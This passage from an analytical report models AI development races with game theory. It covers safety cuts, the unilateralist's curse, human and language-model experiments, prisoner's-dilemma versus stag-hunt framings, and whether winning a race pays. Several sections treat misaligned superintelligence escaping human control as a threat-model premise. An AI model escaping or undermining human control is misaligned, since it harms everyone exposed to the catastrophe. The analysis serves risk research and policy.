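They also find that making a technology safer does not always reduce the total risk. A state that would have waited, or deployed a modest version, may respond to a safety improvement by deploying something more powerful. The improvement may then do less good than expected, or even increase the danger. Past a certain level of safety, though, further improvements always help. So a developer's safety research may succeed technically and still not make a race safer to the same degree.

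#### Luck and information

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this rule with one that allows for luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and more than 99% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the rule becomes that of the 2013 model.

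More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger and public information is less risky than private information. The 2013 warning about openness between rivals therefore applies best to races in which a slight lead is almost sure to win. It only weakly supports secrecy in a field where luck and unforeseen discoveries affect who gets ahead.

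#### More companies, and prizes worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

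They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article applies this to AI executives who warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology, and who sometimes ask for regulation. Such behaviour need not be hypocritical, because a rule that binds everyone would ease the pressure on each firm to keep up.

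The same cutoff matters for proposals to restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can do safety work while still racing, but it increases the risk when the market is crowded.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons companies go too fast. Each wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' stakes as well as its own. In Gan's example, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule on how much of their computing power to devote to research, chosen for the best joint result,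 they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. Gan calculates that impatience and the unshared part of the danger would together justify refusing a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the wish to win has to account for the rest. If every company instantly published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so in the model they would slow to the speed of the common rule.

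These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies chose that speed. Removing the contest for the prize, while each company still bears only part of the danger, closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, it closes 69%. In both cases, removing the contest closes less of the gap if each company is first made to bear the whole danger.

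In Gan's model, each company races harder as the number of companies grows, provided the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same. By contrast, in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Both results are compatible with a lone developer becoming less careful when a rival appears, but whether further rivals add to the danger depends on the assumptions.

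### Mistakes without rivalry

Developers could cause a disaster even if none of them wanted to beat the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement of whether the step is wise, someone will take it more often than is best, because one overly optimistic agent is enough.

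Suppose that five developers are all sincerely committed to safety, but each has built an unsafe system and has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system is about 67%. With ten developers, it would be about 89%.

This chance depends heavily on how independent the developers' judgements are. Developers who use the same tests and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their judgements always agreed, the chance would stay at 20% however many developers there were. Real developers are probably somewhere between full independence and full agreement. They share much of their evidence but weigh it differently, and a company whose leaders think P(doom) is low will tend to approve systems that others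 would hold back.

The curse also gives a group a reason to defer to its more cautious members, which is the "principle of conformity" in the paper's title. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as inherent in all agents. Developers who know that others may err can demand stronger evidence before they act. If each of the five cut its chance of error to 5%, the chance that at least one erred would fall to 23%.

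Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting without general consent and criticises people for invoking the curse to stop others from doing things. This defence is persuasive for experiments whose failures people can survive and learn from, but much weaker for an AI system that might escape human control, since one mistake could be permanent.

Rivalry makes the curse worse, because a developer that fears losing has less time to test a system and a stronger motive to believe favourable results. But part of the problem would remain without rivalry, so even companies on friendly terms would need some shared check on what each of them releases.

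### People playing the race

The models assume that players calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. Each person played a company competing with one anonymous rival. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

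In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

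A player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each get 61 on average at the 10% maximum, but only 27 at the 60% maximum and 7 at the 90%. So in the two riskier groups, both players had good reason to want a safe race. Yet even at the 90% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize and earn about 99 on average.

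Counting from the second round, people chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions at the 10% maximum and in 56% at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would influence how often people chose Unsafe, but neither prediction held. They added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted.

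Their main findings come from analyses they had not planned. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one statistical model, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the evidence about copying. In the fullest model, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this estimate applied only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was barely statistically significant. It was not significant in the model without the player's first move. Winners had also chosen Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe is the faster option. Because the players' moves and positions were not randomly assigned, these patterns do not prove that a rival's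 move or a deficit caused a player's next choice.

The experiment shows that ordinary people will take large risks with their own earnings to win a race, even without any hostility between them, but it does not estimate how often an AI company would cut safety. A setback cost only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and people outside the race. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore have even less reason to be careful than the players did, although the fear of killing everyone might restrain its leaders more than the fear of losing a few pounds restrained the players. The players could not talk to each other or sign an agreement, and they faced no regulators, employees or courts. Unlike AI developers, they knew exactly how risky each choice was.

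### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
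| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but chose its moves differently. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but one of the weakest predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. Individual people also varied far more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

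In further races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these races are a poor test of what the formal models predict about the number of competitors.

Instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers gave some models one of six descriptions of the executive they were playing, ranging from cautious to fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own taste for risk, measured with a gambling task before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

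The models also may not have understood the game well. When Pham and colleagues tested a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers retold the same game as a different story. How often a model chose Unsafe is therefore poor evidence of whether it was cautious about danger or made reckless by competition.

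## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Most models of cutting corners on safety assume that the rivals are already racing. People who think restraint is hopeless usually call the earlier choice, whether to race at all, a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, evidence of a rival's good intentions is useless, because a side would race even if it knew for certain that its rival would hold back. If the choice is a stag hunt instead, such evidence could persuade a side to hold back. The decision then depends heavily on whether the rival will race, and the prediction that "they will" may be wrong.

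### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives a smaller payoff, *B*, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later.

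If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse of the technology and war between great powers.

If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also brings the cost *c*, so it is worthwhile only if the gain is larger than *c*. If the other country accelerates, both will bear *c* anyway, so accelerating in reply brings the same gain without adding to *c* and is always worthwhile.

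With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 2 and when it is above 2.

| Outcome for one country | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline, the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* = 1, but when *c* = 3 it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt. The report's main finding is therefore conditional, despite its title. The researchers do not estimate *A*, *B*, *x* or *c*, so the model cannot show which game the two countries are in. They conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have some way to coordinate.

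Two of the assumptions matter especially. The first is that AGI is certain to arrive, which makes premise 1 of the race argument true by construction and means that even the cautious option is a way of building AGI. The second is that everyone faces the full danger as soon as one country accelerates, even if the slower country wins, so a second country can accelerate without adding to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty countries created more risk than one.

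They also let the race run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn returns from less advanced AI: *C* each if both keep to the baseline, *D* each if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country must keep to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

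In the example with *c* = 1, the second factor is 1. At *p* = 0.5, restraint must give a country at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone would. At *p* = 0.9, an advantage of about 0.11 is enough. If countries can instead respond to a breach by accelerating permanently, and AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, *C* only has to exceed *D*.

Restraint is therefore easier when AGI seems distant. But *p* doesn't depend on what the countries do, so acceleration in this version affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. The result is less reassuring for anyone who expects acceleration to bring AGI much sooner.

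A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that game, mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### When the risk of doom changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by someone who teaches philosophy, gives each side the option of not building at all. The post responds to two defenders of racing. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race because the temptation to break out would be too great. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that mutual restraint could not work unless P(doom) was "well north of 50%".

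The post uses four quantities. *W* is the payoff from winning the race with an AI that stays under control. *L* is the payoff from losing to a rival whose AI stays under control. *D* is the payoff if the winner loses control of its AI, and *q* is the probability of that, or P(doom). If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. *D* is negative, and so is *L* in the basic version, where the loser loses exactly what the winner gains (*L* = −*W*).

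| Our expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0 | (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD* |
| We build | (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* | (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *qD* |

If the rival builds, our payoffs from building and from not building both include the term *qD*, because doom is equally likely whether or not we join in. Joining also gives us an even chance of winning, so building is the better reply whenever *q* is below 1 and winning is better than losing.

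If the rival pauses, the risk of doom exists only if we create it. Pausing is better when *q*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, where |*D*| is the size of the loss from doom. This rearranges to

*q* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

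The table gives the payoffs for *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *D* = −9, on either side of the 10% threshold.

| Outcome for us | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| We build alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| We pause, the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, building alone is the best outcome for us, while at 20% it is worse than a mutual pause. The threshold doesn't depend on *L* or on the chance of winning if both sides race, so however terrible losing would be, that alone can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

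Several people who build or study AI put P(doom) high enough for this to matter. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. At that probability, the game is a stag hunt if doom is more than three times as bad as winning is good. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Elon Musk's figure as around 20%, which raises the threshold to four times, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as 10% to 20%, which puts it between four and nine times. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses. Amodei's figure could also include disasters other than loss of control, which would make the relevant *q* lower.

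The ratio of |*D*| to *W* is just as uncertain. The post describes nine as conservative and 99 as plausible. A reader replied that *W* might be as large as |*D*| or larger, because the winner could direct the resources of the whole reachable universe towards its own values. This objection depends on what a pause leads to. If nobody ever builds superintelligence after a pause, the winner of a race gains everything the technology could bring. If a pause makes superintelligence safer and delays it by twenty years, most of that value is still available, and *W* is little more than the benefit of having it sooner and being in charge. Longtermists should regard a twenty-year delay as trivial, so for them the ratio could be very large.

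Others also model the race as a stag hunt, but for different reasons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that competition for superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", because a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), argue on economic grounds that countries can gain more from AI by cooperating. They describe a stag hunt as a situation in which one party's use of a resource leaves no less for others, though owners can still exclude them. Their argument doesn't depend on a risk of catastrophe, but it offers little reassurance to a government that fears military defeat more than it wants growth.

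### How much trust a pause needs

In a stag hunt, a mutual pause is stable, but pausing is not wise for a side that expects its rival to build. The following calculation extends the post's payoffs and is original to this report. Let *r* be the chance that the rival pauses.

- If the rival pauses, we gain *q*|*D*| − (1 − *q*)*W* by pausing too.
- If the rival builds, we lose (1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*)/2 by pausing, because we give up an even chance of winning.

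When losing is as bad as winning is good, the second amount is (1 − *q*)*W*. Weighting the two amounts by *r* and 1 − *r* shows that pausing pays only if

*r* ≥ (1 − *q*)*W*/(*q*|*D*|).

With |*D*| = 9*W* and *q* = 20%, pausing is worthwhile for us only if the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, this threshold rises to 62%. The table shows the threshold with doom held at nine times as bad as winning is good.

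| P(doom) | Losing as bad as winning is good | Losing three times as bad | Losing as bad as doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 38% |

Fear of losing therefore affects how much trust a pause requires, but not the type of game. Just above the threshold, almost any doubt that the rival will pause justifies building. At the other extreme, someone who would be equally content with either winner, which the 2013 model calls an enmity of zero, loses nothing by pausing while the rival builds, and so needs only some chance that the rival will pause.

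Ash's main argument is that a treaty on superintelligence could leave a country that complies unable to retaliate against a rival that cheats. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and it can still fire back if an enemy attacks. But if superintelligence is as powerful as safety advocates believe, building it is the same act as using it, so a country that keeps to the treaty while its rival builds in secret may discover the breach only after it has lost.

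In the table of payoffs, this is the outcome in which we pause and the rival builds, which is the worst one for us. The possibility of secret building lowers *r*. At a P(doom) of 20%, a side that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good could accept up to a 56% chance of being cheated, but one that thinks losing is as bad as doom could accept no more than 20%. Ash is right that retaliation cannot protect an agreement of this kind. Above the threshold, the danger of its own machine restrains each side, even if nobody is watching. Below it, neither retaliation nor self-interest would hold a side back, and a secret project would be worth starting even against a rival known to be honest.

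### If the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines the case for racing against a rival that is already moving. It compares a leader who deploys AGI with a follower who is beaten to it. A catastrophe would harm both equally, so this harm cancels out when a player compares the two positions. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed it.

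Suppose that deployment costs 1, the loser gets no share of the prize, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and a catastrophe reduces each side's payoff by 9. A player does better as leader than as follower if the prize is worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 0.2 × 9)/0.8, or 3.5. Between these limits is the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy even though they expect a loss. If a catastrophe reduces each side's payoff by 99 instead, the lower limit stays at 1.25 but the upper limit rises to 26. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from deploying.

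Tan's result matches the right-hand column of the LessWrong table, where the rival builds and doom doesn't affect the comparison, but it doesn't apply to the left-hand column, where the rival pauses. Tan explains the difference from RAND's model similarly, saying that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. A player who thinks the rival might pause has to consider both columns, so the size of the catastrophe matters. At a P(doom) of 20%, with losing as bad as winning is good, raising |*D*| from 9*W* to 99*W* lowers the trust required to justify pausing from 44% to 4%.

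The cancellation also disappears if one player believes it is safer than the other. Tan adds a "saviour premium", equal to the cost of catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 75%, a catastrophe cost of 9 gives a premium of 0.45 and lowers the prize needed for deployment from 1.25 to about 0.69. With a catastrophe cost of 99, the premium is 4.95, which exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AI with no economic value. Premise 3 of the race argument, that we would build more safely, can therefore make the people who most fear AI the quickest to release it. The premium depends on the player's belief about its own safety, even if that belief is false.

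#### A second machine can be dangerous too

The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat any later ones or stop anyone from building them. In the comments, the author acknowledges that a loser's misaligned AI might also cause doom. Entering the race would then add a second source of danger, and pausing could be better even if a rival builds.

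A further extension of the payoffs, again not taken from any source, shows when this happens. Suppose the loser's AI is also misaligned with probability *q*, independently of the winner's, and that a misaligned loser's AI causes doom with probability *k* even if the winner's AI is safe. With *L* = −*W*, pausing is better against a builder when

*q* > *W*/(*k*|*D*|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and a misaligned second AI always causes it, each side should pause whatever the other does once P(doom) exceeds about 11%. The post calls this a "harmony" game. The threshold rises to 22% if a misaligned second AI causes doom only half the time. A side with a P(doom) of 20% is then still in a stag hunt, but it needs only a 7% chance that its rival will pause to justify pausing itself, compared with 44% when the loser's AI is harmless. If *k*, the chance that a misaligned second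 AI causes doom, is below 1/9, no P(doom) is high enough to make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does.

Fear of losing affects the type of game. At *k* = 1, if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for pausing when the other side builds rises from 11% to 25%. Whether the two AIs fail independently also matters. If both sides use the same methods and make the same mistakes, the second AI adds less danger, because it tends to fail in cases where the first has already failed.

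#### A country that pauses can still win

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find another reason to pause when a rival is racing. In their model, a country that pauses stops temporarily to make its system fully safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The pausing country falls behind but may still win, and its superintelligence would then be safe, so pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe.

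Suppose two equally capable states each value a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 0, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under the formulas, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once the ratio reaches about 8.9, each state should pause whatever its rival does. With twice as much uncertainty, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

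Two states may face different incentives when one is ahead. If the leader's advantage is somewhat larger than the ground the laggard could gain by racing, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader should pause and the laggard should race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and reassuring the leader would not stop the laggard from racing.

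All these figures depend on the assumption that a state that pauses has a real chance of winning. If pausing meant certain defeat, it would not reduce the danger from a rival that keeps racing, and Tan's cancellation would apply.

### Racing is not proof that racing pays

Katja Grace had challenged the arms race comparison years before the LessWrong post, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which sets out three games. In an ordinary arms race, building costs 1 and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, so both build. In a "suicide race", everyone is destroyed if either side builds, so neither has a reason to start. In a "safety-or-suicide race", building leads to destruction half the time and otherwise to the usual contest for power. A side that builds alone expects −1, a side that holds back while the other builds expects −10, and each side expects −6 if both build,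 so the best choice is to do whatever the other side does.

With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody should enter. Grace points out that the payoffs are invented, and extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as spending the research budget. The exercise is useful because it shows that building first can be the best or the worst choice, depending on a probability that nobody knows.

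Grace uses the comparison with cities racing to drag in Trojan horses to separate what people are doing from what is in their interest. In the same post, Grace imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but that won't win them a prize. The distinction matters to Grace because people use the word "race" to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals they assume are immovably committed to winning.

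Readers objected that the comparison makes refusal look too easy. Soldiers hidden in a horse destroy only the city that takes it in, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would harm everyone. One reader proposed a version in which all the competitors live inside the same walls and drag horses into different districts. Another concluded that the only rational strategies are to play as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole game.

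The objection is right about the danger. If two cities share walls, refusing a horse doesn't protect one city from the soldiers in the other's, so the risk of doom cancels out when the rival builds. But Grace's narrower point still holds. Seeing rivals race is good evidence that they will keep building, which lowers *r*, but much weaker evidence that P(doom) is low or that winning is worth the risk. A player who treats it as evidence of all three is likely to keep racing even when an agreement is available.

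Each side can also divide its effort between capability and safety instead of either racing at full speed or stopping. Grace modeled this choice, assuming that half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed and would make somewhat worse use of winning than we would. Putting all our effort into safety reduces our chance of winning from 50% to zero, but it is still our best choice because it brings the rival halfway to full safety. Grace warns that the model is crude. The example also depends on the rival using our safety research, which a hostile or hurried rival might not do.

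### Whose payoffs count

The threshold applies to each player's own estimate of P(doom), since players can't act on a true probability they don't know. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, a founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Two players with estimates this far apart would be playing different games, even if they agreed about everything else.

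A player with a very low *q* may be in deadlock, meaning that it prefers a race to a mutual pause. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and losing is only half as bad as winning is good, a player is in deadlock when its P(doom) is below about 2.7%. The side more likely to win can be in deadlock even when the other side is not. With a 70% chance of winning, it would prefer the race if its P(doom) were below about 4%, even if losing is as bad as winning is good. A player in deadlock has no reason to sign an agreement until it changes its mind about the danger or its chances of winning.

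One optimistic side can also prevent cooperation in what would otherwise be a stag hunt. Suppose one side puts P(doom) at 20% and the other at 2%, and both value winning at 1, losing at −1 and doom at −9. The optimist has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it builds whatever the other side does. The pessimist would pause if the optimist did, but it knows the optimist will build, so it builds too, for an expected payoff of −1.8 rather than −2.6. Mutual racing is then the only equilibrium, although both sides would still prefer that neither built. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way.

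Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are shifting towards restraint. They cite open letters by researchers, polls showing public fear of extinction, and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. These are indirect signs of what the people who control AI programmes believe, since a government can fund a safety institute and still think that losing to its rival is the greater danger.

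The people who decide may also have different stakes from everyone else. The LessWrong post notes that Sam Altman calls P(doom) "not zero" and that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, calls it "probably non-negligible". It argues from these statements, and from the higher figures given by Amodei and Musk, that cooperation with China should be possible by the executives' own estimates. But an executive's estimate must exceed the threshold set by that executive's own payoffs, not just zero.

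Those payoffs may favour speed. One reader of the post observed that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Someone who thinks this way might consider winning about as good as doom is bad, which would put the threshold at 50%. At a P(doom) of 25%, that person would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while a society that considered doom nine times as bad as winning is good would be in a stag hunt. Revenue also favours speed, because a company can earn large sums from each new model long before anyone reaches AGI.

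Most people are not players in the race, but they would share fully in a catastrophe. Grace argued in TIME that advanced AI itself might win such a race, and that the public should be wary of letting researchers and investors decide whether to run it.

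## Is it in a country's interest to win the race?

Every payoff table so far has assigned a value to winning, but a government has to decide what winning would bring. The answer bears on premise 2, the claim that it matters greatly who builds the technology first. Advocates of a national race expect the winner to gain lasting military dominance and the loser to live under it. Some critics reply that these assumptions make the race too dangerous to enter, while others doubt that the winner would dominate anyone.

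### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that winning is in a country's interest in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the Gulf War, where the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

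Nuclear weapons might not protect a country that lost the race. A country with superintelligence could track submarines with better sensors, sabotage launchers with tiny drones and shoot down any missiles that remained. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself.

Aschenbrenner also expects the advantage to last. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or rebel. Machines built to obey would remove that check, and a ruling party could hold power permanently. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world in which people can still correct their mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on American values being superior.

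The third part of the case concerns safety. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty "fanciful" because breaking out of it would be tempting. The arms agreements of the 1980s were more stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much from a secret crash programme. He would rather the United States "cash in" part of a long lead to work on safety. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules.

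Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to lead. He told ChinaTalk that powerful AI would be like a new country of 10 million polymathic Nobel Prize winners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how the coalition could stay ahead by denying China advanced chips, stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and spreading American AI abroad. The lead would attract more partners, who would enlarge the market for American AI and strengthen the coalition's influence over Beijing.

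Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. That is a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, though Amodei still thinks the stakes are military. He warns, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and that even if those projects escaped disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies".

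### Could victory defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a race would then be self-defeating.

If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China would have as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, gambling that a limited strike would not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this:

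- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely given the energy, equipment and people it would need.
- China might expect to win, but only if the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar bind. If China can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

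Under the same assumptions, losing control is more likely. A lead is decisive only if capabilities jump faster than rivals can follow, which is also when researchers have the least time to develop methods of control. A system able to defeat China's armed forces would also threaten the United States if it escaped human control.

Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The company, official or agency in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup far easier. This objection applies directly to Aschenbrenner, who wants to preserve a society that can correct its mistakes. The risk of a coup makes an American victory less valuable, but someone who thinks American democracy might survive superintelligence, and that Chinese rule would certainly be despotic, can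 still prefer that the United States win.

The warning about war is less secure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Matthew Rendall joined Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in warning of three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. But they also give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A deliberate attack, like the proposed standoff called MAIM, therefore requires a government that believes in superintelligence strongly enough to risk nuclear war.

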